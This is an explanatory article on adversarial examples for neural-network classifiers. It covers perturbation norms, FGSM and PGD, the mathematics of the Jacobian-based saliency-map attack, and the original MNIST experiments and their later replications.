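# Adversarial input regions of neural networks: how they are found, measured and explained

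## What is an adversarial input, and what would it mean to describe all of them?

An adversarial example is an input made by slightly changing a correctly classified one so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it while people still see the original class. The best-known cases are photographs. Small changes to the pixel values can make an image classifier label a vehicle "ostrich". Malware detectors, speech recognisers and translation systems have the same weakness. Most research studies these inputs one at a time, developing attacks that find them and defences meant to stop the attacks. A smaller line of work studies the whole set, including its size, its shape and whether it can be computed. The results depend on the definition, because researchers have used the word "adversarial" for different sets.

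People were fooling classifiers on purpose before deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the idea to work on spam filters, which spammers evaded by adding characters to their emails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs "adversarial examples". They took images that AlexNet, then a leading photo classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. The search succeeded on every network and sample they tried, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

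Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. On adversarial versions with about a sixteenth of that distortion, accuracy was 0%. Adversarial inputs therefore lie very close to ordinary ones, but random sampling nearby would rarely find one. Many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another, sometimes one trained on entirely different images.

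### Classifiers, regions and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and returns one score per class. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so an MNIST classifier takes 784 features between 0 and 1 and returns ten scores. These raw scores are called logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. All the inputs labelled "7" make up the decision region of 7, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. Every possible input falls into some region, even if it looks nothing like a digit.

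A gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast one output rises or falls as each feature increases. The Jacobian collects the slopes of all the outputs, which for MNIST means 784 times 10 numbers. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights so that the loss, a measure of its error, goes down. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the slopes with respect to the input.

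*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a network small enough to draw. It has two inputs and one output, and was trained to compute the logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the correct output is the AND of the rounded values. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), so the correct output is 0 for both, and raising the second input by 0.06 makes the network wrong. The output rises very steeply between these points. Where either input is close to 0, the output is nearly flat, so an attacker would waste effort searching there.

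### How large is a change?

To define "slightly", we need a way to measure the size of a change. Suppose an input has four features and we change them by (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The L0 norm of this change is the number of features that changed, which is 2. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one feature, which is 0.4.

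The choice of norm determines which attacks count as small. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.01 gives an L0 norm of 784, an L2 norm of 0.28 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three norms. Sparse attacks, such as JSMA, the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, keep L0 low but may change a few features by a lot. For colour images, L0 also depends on how changes are counted, because each pixel has three channels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its channels changes. Counting channels separately can give up to three times as many changes for the same image.

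None of these norms measures how different two images look to people, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Researchers use them because they are exact. Each attack has a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed in a stated norm, and anyone can check whether the attack stayed within it. Some budgets are too large to be a useful test. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

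### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Papernot and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change δ to an input x such that the network's output for x + δ is the one the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues had posed nearly the same problem, measuring the change with the L2 norm and requiring every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. The function has too many bends for ordinary optimisation to solve the problem exactly on a network of realistic size, so every practical attack is an approximation. Later work often sets a limit on the size of δ instead and looks for the change within that limit that raises the loss most.

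A targeted attack changes an input so that the network assigns it to one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. One way to build an untargeted attack is to run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the smallest change. Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that targeted attacks on images needed only modestly larger changes than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

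Papernot and colleagues classify attacks in a grid. One side lists four goals, from easy to hard. Confidence reduction only makes the network less sure of its answer. Misclassification changes the answer to any other class. Targeted misclassification produces an input, possibly made from scratch, that the network puts in a chosen class. Source/target misclassification starts from a specific input, such as a particular handwritten 0, and makes the network read it as a chosen class, such as 7. In later work, "targeted attack" usually means this last goal. The other side of the grid lists five levels of attacker knowledge, in loosely decreasing order of strength.

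| Level | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The network, its weights, its training data and training method | Rebuild and study the whole system |
| Architecture | The layers and the weights, but not the data | Run the network and compute its gradients |
| Training data | A similar dataset, but not the network | Train a stand-in and attack that |
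| Oracle | Answers to inputs of the attacker's choosing, perhaps a limited number | Change an input and watch the output |
| Samples | A collection of inputs with the network's outputs | Look for patterns, probably only with very many pairs |

JSMA pursues the hardest goal and assumes the second level of knowledge. Researchers have since reduced the five levels to two. A white-box attack uses the network's weights. A black-box attack either uses only the network's outputs or is built on a stand-in network and relies on transfer to the original.

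Tests of a defence normally assume a white-box attacker, even where a real attacker would know less. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify this by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the whole system except for a small, replaceable key. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true. The attacker's goal assumed in a test should depend on the application. For example, the maker of a malware detector cares about malicious files that pass as harmless, but may not mind harmless files being flagged as malicious.

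### Two standard attacks

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

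Here J is the loss and y is the correct label. The L-infinity norm of the change is therefore at most ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. On GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier, it changed the label of an example image with ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as a sign that networks behave almost linearly.

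Projected gradient descent takes many small gradient-sign steps, and whenever a step leaves the allowed budget, it moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and is often run from several. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final loss values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but noted that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist where gradients don't lead to them.

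Both methods remain in use. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison meant for students to reproduce, runs the two side by side. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the single-step method alone, since many defences stop it almost completely but still fail against stronger attacks.

### Three sets under one name

The small AND network illustrates what it might mean to list every adversarial input of a network. Its possible inputs form a square. The correct answer is 1 in the upper right quarter, where both coordinates are at least 0.5, and 0 everywhere else. The network's own boundary between 0 and 1 is a curve. On the right-hand edge of the square, where the first input is 1, the curve crosses at a height of about 0.4, when it should cross at 0.5.

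The error region is the set of all inputs the network gets wrong. Its definition doesn't depend on a starting point or a perturbation budget. On the right-hand edge, it is the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5, where the network outputs 1 but the correct answer is 0.

The wrong inputs within a budget are only the part of the error region that an attacker can reach from a given starting point. An attacker who starts at height 0.37, where the network is right, and has a budget of 0.1 along the edge can reach heights from 0.27 to 0.47. The network is wrong from 0.4 to 0.47. An attacker who starts at height 0.1 with the same budget can't reach any wrong inputs, even though the error region is the same.

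Another set, the label changes, contains every reachable input that the network labels differently from the starting point, whichever label is correct. From 0.37 with a budget of 0.1, this set is the same stretch as before. With a budget of 0.2, it also includes the points from 0.5 to 0.57, where the network correctly answers 1. A move from 0.45, where the network is wrong, to a point below 0.4, where it is right, also counts as a label change.

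Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) formalise the distinction in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Let h be the network, c the true label, x the starting input and x′ the changed one. Their preferred definition requires h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so x′ must lie in the error region. "Prediction change" requires h(x′) ≠ h(x). "Corrupted instance" requires h(x′) ≠ c(x), which compares the network's output on x′ with the true label of x. The three definitions agree if the network classifies x correctly and no change within the budget alters the true class. Both conditions are reasonable for a recognisable photograph and a tiny budget.

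Without those conditions, the definitions can give very different results. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, but many inputs just across the true boundary can still count as adversarial under the other two definitions. Diochnos and colleagues also analyzed rules that take a string of random bits and output yes only if every bit on a checklist is 1. Suppose the learned checklist has 50 bits and the true one has 5. By their formulas, it takes an average of about 25 bit flips to change the learned rule's output, but at most 6 to reach an input that the rule gets wrong. Measuring robustness by label changes would therefore overestimate it by a factor of at least four.

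The error region can be hard to define because it requires a true label for every input. The rounding convention supplies one for the AND network, but MNIST has no equivalent rule. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST's size. Nearly all of them look like static, and the network classifies each one as a digit. If static has no true class, all of those classifications are mistakes, so the error region fills almost the whole space and we learn next to nothing from it about the particular network. If static doesn't count, someone has to decide where static ends and bad handwriting begins, and the size of the error region depends on that decision.

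People have built such inputs on purpose. Papernot and colleagues cite the "fooling images" of Nguyen and colleagues, including a picture of noise that a network confidently labelled a television. A fooling image has no source class, so it isn't an adversarial example in the sense used here, though it may well belong on any list of inputs the network gets wrong. Goradel and colleagues assume that each input has one true label, and observe that the competing definitions nearly coincide when the network is accurate and the changes are small. This is reasonable close to the test images but doesn't help with the rest of the input space.

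An adversarial region is a connected set of adversarial examples, meaning that you can move from any one to any other without leaving the set. Describing such a region around one test image requires only the image's label and a limit on the changes small enough that they can't alter its true class. Describing everything the network gets wrong also requires deciding which inputs count and what each one truly shows.

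### Success rates, and why a failed attack proves nothing

The success rate of an attack is the share of attempted adversarial examples that reach the attacker's goal within the budget. Without a budget, the success rate is meaningless, because an attack can always change an image of a 3 until it really is a 7. Carlini and colleagues use this fact to test the attacker's code. An attack with no limit on the change should reach 100%, and if it doesn't, the code contains a bug.

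Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. It is hard to measure because the network must be right under all of these changes. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those, the attack's success rate is 63% and robust accuracy is at most 35%. If a different attack then succeeds on 50 of the remaining 350, the upper bound drops to 30%. Attacks can lower this bound, but they can't show that no other attack would lower it further. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting results image by image, so that an image passes only if every attack fails on it.

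Defensive distillation is the standard example of a training method that made adversarial examples harder for existing attacks to find without removing them. It cut the success rate of those attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one for each norm, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. This kind of failure is called gradient masking. The gradients become flat or misleading, so attacks that follow them fail, but the set of adversarial inputs is no smaller than before.

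Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. Even after researchers had published guidelines for testing, 13 more defences turned out to be less robust than claimed, according to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended network so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. An attack that misses those is too weak to support any claim about the original network, but one that finds them can still miss adversarial examples in the original. One successful attack proves that a network has an adversarial example near a given image, but showing that it has none requires a proof that covers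 every point within the budget.

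## How does a saliency map choose which features to change?

JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, tries to make a network output a chosen wrong class by changing only a few input features. In each round, it computes how fast every output changes with every input feature, combines these slopes into a score for each feature, and changes the features with the highest scores. It repeats this on the altered input until the network outputs the chosen class or the attack reaches its limit on changes.

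### What the slopes of the AND network show

The two-input AND network is small enough to write out in full. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through the sigmoid function φ, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Papernot and colleagues set the constant terms to zero, so the network computes

h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂)

h₂ = φ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

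F = φ(w₃₁h₁ + w₃₂h₂)

The output rises from 0.11 to 0.95 between (1, 0.37) and (1, 0.43), an average slope of 14. Since the output always stays between 0 and 1, it can't keep rising at that rate over a distance of more than about 0.07. A plot of the slope over the whole square therefore has a narrow spike along the network's decision boundary and is nearly flat elsewhere.

The chain rule explains where the spike lies. The slope of a sigmoid is its output times one minus its output, so the slope of F with respect to the second input is

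∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) · [w₃₁ · h₁(1 − h₁) · w₁₂ + w₃₂ · h₂(1 − h₂) · w₂₂]

The factor F(1 − F) is largest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, exactly on the boundary. When the output is 0.01, the factor is about 25 times smaller. The hidden neurons have the same kind of factor, which shrinks when their outputs are close to 0 or 1.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that attackers should concentrate on features with large slopes, which makes the search shorter and the total change smaller. But the spike marks where the network's answer changes, whether or not the new answer is wrong. A network that computed the rounded AND perfectly would also have a spike, at a height of 0.5, and an attacker who crossed it would get a correct answer. The move from 0.37 to 0.43 produces an error only because this network's boundary is in the wrong place. JSMA has no information about the true class and relies on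 a limit on the number of changed features to keep the image recognisable to people.

### The forward derivative, layer by layer

Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian of the whole network the forward derivative, and compute it from input to output.

Take a neuron p that receives the outputs hₘ of the previous layer, with weights wₚₘ and a constant bₚ. It computes the sum zₚ = Σₘ wₚₘhₘ + bₚ and outputs hₚ = f(zₚ), where f is its activation function. If the slopes of the previous layer with respect to feature xᵢ are known, the chain rule gives the slope of this neuron:

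∂hₚ/∂xᵢ = f′(zₚ) · Σₘ wₚₘ · ∂hₘ/∂xᵢ

Suppose two neurons feed into p with weights 2 and −1, their slopes with respect to a pixel are 0.3 and 0.1, and f′(zₚ) is 0.2. The slope of p is then 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.1. The calculation starts at the input layer, where the slope of a feature is 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to any other feature. Applying the rule layer by layer then gives the slopes of the outputs. An attacker who has the weights can compute every term.

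The method works on any network whose connections contain no loops and whose activation functions have a derivative. The second condition excludes very few networks, because ordinary training requires it too.

The forward derivative differentiates the network's outputs with respect to the input features, while training uses the same chain rule to differentiate the loss with respect to the weights. The fast gradient sign method differentiates the loss with respect to the input, which gives 784 derivatives for an MNIST digit. The forward derivative has ten times as many, one for each pixel and class, so an attacker can see how a pixel affects the output for "7" separately from the output for "1".

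### From slopes to a saliency score

Researchers had already used saliency maps to display which pixels of an image matter most for a network's label. An adversarial saliency map scores the same pixels by their usefulness to an attacker. Let t be the target class, and for each feature i define two numbers:

Tᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ, the slope of the target class

Oᵢ = the sum of ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

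If the attacker wants to increase features, the score is

S(i) = 0 if Tᵢ < 0 or Oᵢ > 0; otherwise S(i) = Tᵢ · |Oᵢ|

The map excludes features with a negative Tᵢ, because increasing them would lower the output for the target class. It also excludes features with a positive Oᵢ, because increasing them would raise the other classes taken together, and one of those might stay ahead of the target. It ranks the remaining features by Tᵢ times the absolute value of Oᵢ. This product favours features that both raise the target and lower the other classes over features that mainly do one. For example, a feature with slopes of 4 and −4 scores 16, while one with slopes of 7 and −1 scores 7.

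If the attacker wants to decrease features, both conditions are reversed:

S(i) = 0 if Tᵢ > 0 or Oᵢ < 0; otherwise S(i) = |Tᵢ| · Oᵢ

The slopes still describe what happens when a feature increases, so lowering a feature raises the target class's output when Tᵢ is negative and reduces the other classes' output when Oᵢ is positive.

Both formulas are rules of thumb and are not derived from the problem of finding the smallest change. Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers could define other maps, and that the choice of map can strongly affect how much of the input they have to alter.

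### Why JSMA changes pixels in pairs

On images, very few single pixels pass both conditions. JSMA therefore scores pairs. It adds up the target slopes of the two pixels, adds up their slopes for the other classes, and applies the same conditions and the same product to the sums. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels:

| | Target slope | Sum of other slopes | Passes both conditions? | Score |
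|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | No, the other classes rise | 0 |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | No, the target class falls | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes | 26.55 |

Both pixels look useful on their own. Increasing p raises the target class by 5 for every 0.1 it adds to the other classes combined, and increasing q lowers the target by 0.5 but lowers the others' total by 6. The single-pixel rule discards both because it rejects any pixel that lowers the target or raises the others' total, however slightly. In a pair, one pixel can offset a small unwanted effect of the other.

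Carlini and Wagner found that the success of JSMA "falls off dramatically" when it does not choose features in pairs. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, also got better results from pairs than from single features in their modified version of the attack, although each round took longer. Groups of three or more would be more flexible, but an MNIST image has about 80 million groups of three pixels to search.

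### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above use F, the network's outputs, which in a classifier are normally probabilities. In their experiments, however, Papernot and colleagues computed the slopes from the logits, before the softmax, so the map measures something different.

The probabilities always add up to 1. If increasing a pixel raises the target's probability at a rate of 5, the other probabilities must fall at a combined rate of exactly 5. In the notation used here, Oᵢ = −Tᵢ for every pixel. The second condition then holds whenever the first one does, and the score becomes

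S(i) = Tᵢ · |−Tᵢ| = Tᵢ²

With probabilities, the saliency map therefore only ranks pixels by the target's slope. The pixel pair in the table couldn't occur, since slopes of 5 and 0.1 don't cancel. Searching through pairs would be pointless, because the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest target slopes. An attacker could get the same ranking from the gradient of the usual training loss for the target class, −log Fₜ, without computing the rest of the Jacobian. Logits, however, have no fixed sum, so a pixel can raise the target's logit and the others at the same time, and the two conditions test different things.

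Papernot and colleagues give another reason for using logits, which is that the softmax produces extreme slopes and makes the map less accurate. The derivative of the softmax, which Combey and colleagues write in logarithmic form, shows what this involves. With Z for the logits and the sum running over all classes k other than t,

∂log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

The slope of the probability itself is Fₜ times this expression. Fₜ can be tiny at the start of an attack. For three sample digits from the original experiments, every wrong class has a probability below one in a million. A tiny Fₜ makes all the slopes for the target class extremely small, but it doesn't change their order because it is the same for every pixel. The order is lost only if the computer rounds the slopes to zero.

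In the exact expression, each competing class counts in proportion to its current probability. The logit version of JSMA counts them all equally, which can lead it to choose poor features. Combey and colleagues describe an input with probabilities of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for all the rest, where the attacker wants class 2. Class 1 is the only serious competitor. The probabilities of the classes from 4 upwards can't fall, but their logits still contribute to the score.

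The attack can even pick a pixel that makes the target class less likely. Suppose that increasing a pixel raises the logit of class 2, the target, at a rate of 1 and that of class 1 at a rate of 4, lowers that of class 4 at a rate of 6, and does not change the others. The target slope is 1 and the other slopes add up to −2, so the pixel meets both conditions. By the exact formula, however, log F₂ changes at a rate of 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.49, so the target becomes less likely.

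JSMA can also reject a useful pixel when it uses logits, as an example from Carlini and Wagner shows. If increasing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, JSMA won't increase it, even though a class with a logit around −100 has practically no probability before or after the change. Carlini and Wagner were surprised that the logit version works on ordinary networks at all. Combey and colleagues correct the problem by multiplying each competing class's slope by its probability.

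Experiments don't clearly favour logits either. Papernot and colleagues report better results with logits but give no figures. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, attacked every correctly classified MNIST test image and recorded the target class that took the fewest rounds. The logit version changed 52.0 pixels on average and the probability version 17.9. Carlini and Wagner, who chose targets at random, also found that logits needed more changes on MNIST, 56 against 45. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that logits needed fewer, 58 against 110, while Wiyatno and Xu again found that probabilities needed fewer. The two teams used different networks and different ways of choosing the target, so it's hard to say why they disagree. On MNIST, the simple ranking by target slope did better than the full map in both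 studies.

### The loop and its settings

The attacker starts with a correctly classified image, a target class and three settings. The step size θ is the amount added to each selected pixel. The maximum distortion Υ is the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. The search domain Γ is the list of pixels still available, and at the start it contains all of them. Each round then goes as follows:

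1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search domain and select the best one.
3. Add θ to both pixels, keeping their values between 0 and 1.
4. Remove a changed pixel from the search domain if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the new image and read off its label.

The loop ends when the network assigns the target class, the attack has used up its rounds, or the search domain is empty. Each round changes two of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, so a maximum distortion of Υ percent allows 784 × Υ / 200 rounds, rounded down. Papernot and colleagues used 14.5% in their main experiment, which allows 56 rounds and changes at most 112 pixels. Their pseudocode has no rule for rounds where no pixel pair meets the conditions. Wiyatno and Xu's variant stops in that case.

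To increase pixel values, Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which turns each selected pixel fully white in one step. They had found that smaller or negative values made the attack change more pixels. With this setting, every selected pixel leaves the search domain immediately, so each round has fewer pixel pairs to score. To decrease pixel values, they used −1, which turns each selected pixel black.

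The slope describes the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, but JSMA uses it to decide whether to move the pixel across its whole range. This would fail badly on the AND network, where the slope at (1, 0) is almost zero although a full step changes the answer. In larger classifiers, the slope seems to be a better guide to the effect of a large step. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the target's logit rose almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. They used examples from their own attack, so the finding may not carry over exactly to JSMA's single-pixel jumps. It gives some support to using logits, since the probability along the same line follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. JSMA also recomputes all the slopes after each round, which limits how far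 an error can spread.

The score doesn't depend on how far a pixel's value can still change. A pixel at 0.95 and a pixel at 0 may have the same slopes, but the first can rise by only 0.05. Combey and colleagues add a factor for the remaining distance in one of their variants. They also leave out pixels that are already at the maximum when the attack starts, whereas the original search domain includes them.

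Smaller steps spread the change over more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu tested this with a variant of JSMA that can raise or lower pixels and isn't tied to one target class. When they reduced the step from 1 to 0.1 and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.5, the average number of changed MNIST pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the L2 norm of the change fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Full steps are therefore better for an attacker who only needs to keep the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) low, though someone who wants the image to look more natural may prefer smaller ones.

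### What it costs to score every pair

An image with M pixels has M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so a 28 by 28 digit has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936. Each round removes two pixels from the search domain, so an attack that runs for all 56 rounds scores about 15 million pairs in total. Papernot and colleagues still needed less than a second per adversarial example.

Photographs take much more computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photo classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs. That is 64 times as many pixels as a digit but about 4,100 times as many pairs. The attack has to go through all the pairs again in every round. If it treats each pixel's three colour channels as separate features, as JSMA does, the number of pairs rises to about 11.3 billion.

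Carlini and Wagner ran into this limit with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network took images of 299 by 299 pixels with three channels, and they estimated that each round of the search would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion, counting each pair of features in both orders. They had already made an existing implementation of JSMA 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy, but it still needed too much computation to run on these images. Their results therefore list JSMA as failing on every image, which isn't evidence that the photographs were hard to attack by changing a few pixels.

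Choosing the pair takes most of this work. The per-pixel sums Tᵢ and Oᵢ are computed only once per round, and each pair then takes two additions and a multiplication, but the number of pairs makes the search slow. Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, skip most pairs by requiring one member to be among the few pixels with the strongest target slopes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, still call the original attack impractical for large datasets because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of features.

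### What a greedy search can miss

Papernot and colleagues describe their algorithm as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". In each round it changes the pair of pixels that looks best at that moment, and it never undoes a change, even one that later turns out to be unnecessary. With full steps it can't undo a change, because a pixel leaves the search domain once it is changed.

The attack also scores only a small fraction of the possible changes. To alter four pixels, it scores 612,307 pairs over two rounds, while an MNIST image has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels. The best set may contain neither of the pixels selected in the first round, and some combinations have effects that can't be predicted from the slopes of the individual pixels. In the AND network, an extreme case, both slopes are close to zero near (0, 0), but raising both inputs to 1 takes the output from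 0 to 1.

JSMA can change far more pixels than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change, finds an adversarial example, fixes the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. On MNIST it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 and 45 for the two versions of JSMA. The true minimum may be lower still, because this search is also greedy, and Carlini and Wagner don't claim that it finds the smallest set.

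A network can appear robust because JSMA changes more pixels than necessary. For the target class that was hardest to reach from each image, the logit version of JSMA changed 180 pixels on average, while the attack by Carlini and Wagner changed 33. With a limit of 112 pixels, JSMA would probably fail on many of these images, even though they have adversarial examples well within the limit. A search that only brightens pixels also can't find examples that require darkening some.

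An attack can also fail only because of the layer from which the attacker takes the slopes. Defensive distillation makes a network's logits very large, so the softmax slopes round to zero. On MNIST networks trained this way, Wiyatno and Xu found that JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of images when it used probabilities. When it used logits and the same increasing steps, it succeeded on all of them and changed 37.1 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had reported that the logit version also fails on distilled networks, so two implementations of the same attack can lead to opposite conclusions about a defence.

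## What did the first large experiment on handwritten digits find?

In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA 270,000 times on MNIST digits. In 97.10% of the attempts, the network gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

### The network and the attempts

The network was a version of LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits. It had two layers of small filters that slide across the image, with 20 filters in the first and 50 in the second, followed by a layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs. After training, it classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly, close to the best results of the time.

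Papernot and colleagues began with ten images, one of each digit, and tried to turn each into the nine other classes with no limit on the number of changed pixels. All 90 attempts succeeded, with between 2 and 108 pixels changed. The attack also reached every class from a completely black image. People can recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which suggests that the saliency map identifies some of the strokes that make up a digit. The network also classified the other images as their target digits, although they don't clearly look like digits.

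The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the MNIST training, validation and test sets, and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong digits. Each step turned the chosen pixels fully white, and the 14.5% limit allowed 112 pixels to change. The success rate was 97.05% on both training and test images and 97.19% on validation images, so the network was just as easy to fool on images it had learned from as on new ones.

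Papernot and colleagues chose the 14.5% limit after finding that larger limits hardly raised the success rate. Most of the roughly 7,800 failed attempts would therefore probably have failed even if more pixels could be changed. The reported average change, including failures, is 4.44%. This doesn't quite fit the other figures, because it implies that the failed attempts changed 18.5% of the pixels on average, which is more than the limit allowed. One of the published numbers is probably slightly off, but not by enough to affect the main result.

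Darkening pixels worked less well. In 9,000 attempts, it succeeded 64.7% of the time and changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so an attack that can only darken has far fewer pixels to work with.

### How much depends on the particular network

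Combey and colleagues repeated the experiment on a LeNet they had trained themselves, with the same limit and the same full steps. JSMA succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts on the test images and changed 44.63 pixels on average. They attributed the difference to better training, since their network classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, compared with 98.93% for the original. They then trained a second, slightly less accurate LeNet, and on 1,000 test images the success rate was 96.7%, almost the original figure. That was about nine percentage points higher than on their first network, although the two networks' accuracy on test images differed by only about half a point.

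On the better network, Combey and colleagues ran their variant of JSMA, which accounts for how far each pixel can still move. The success rate on the same images rose to 98.68%, so at least 89% of JSMA's failed attempts had an adversarial example within the limit that the search had missed.

The original experiment found that, for nearly every digit and nearly every wrong class, changing at most 112 pixels could make the one network tested put the image in that class. This doesn't establish a success rate for neural networks in general. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the attack should do worse on larger networks, but they didn't test any, and MNIST images are unusually simple because they are small, grey, centred and mostly black. The experiment also doesn't measure the size of any adversarial region, because each successful attempt gives only the first adversarial point the search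 reached.

### Which digits were easy to change

Papernot and colleagues broke down the 90,000 attempts on test images by the digit they started from and the digit they aimed for.

| | Harder | Easier |
|---|---|---|
| As a starting digit | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
| As a target digit | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

The pairs with low success rates were also the ones where successful attempts changed the most pixels. We'd expect this with a fixed limit, because when a pair needs more changes on average, more of its attempts will run into the limit.

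The researchers followed the class probabilities during the attack to find out which stage made some pairs of starting and target digits harder than others. In the hard pairs, it took more changes before the network stopped classifying the image as the original digit. After that, the number of further changes needed to reach the target was about the same for all pairs. The researchers connected the difference with the network's confidence, which was higher for some starting digits than for others.

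Confidence in the starting digit can explain why a 0 is harder to change than a 7, but not why 1 is a hard target from almost any starting digit. Part of the reason may be that the attack only adds white pixels. A 1 is a thin stroke, so turning a 0 into a 1 would naturally mean erasing most of the 0, while an 8 has a lot of white and can be approached by adding more. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, observe that on MNIST the number of bright pixels alone predicts the class 8 fairly well. If a network has learned to use this, any attack that brightens pixels will push images towards 8. The ranking of the digits may therefore depend as much on the direction of JSMA's changes as on the network.

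### Hardness

A success rate depends on the chosen limit, and an average number of changes leaves out the failures. Papernot and colleagues wanted one number per pair that used both. They call it the hardness of a target class t for a source class s:

H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average percentage of pixels changed at that success rate. In practice, they ran the attack with several limits, recorded τ and ε for each, and added up the area under the resulting curve with the trapezoidal rule:

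H(s,t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

Suppose we attack one pair with three limits. With the tightest, 20% of attempts succeed and change 1% of the pixels on average. With the next, 70% succeed and change 3%, and with the loosest, 90% succeed and change 5%. The hardness is then

(0.7 − 0.2) · (1 + 3)/2 + (0.9 − 0.7) · (3 + 5)/2 = 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8

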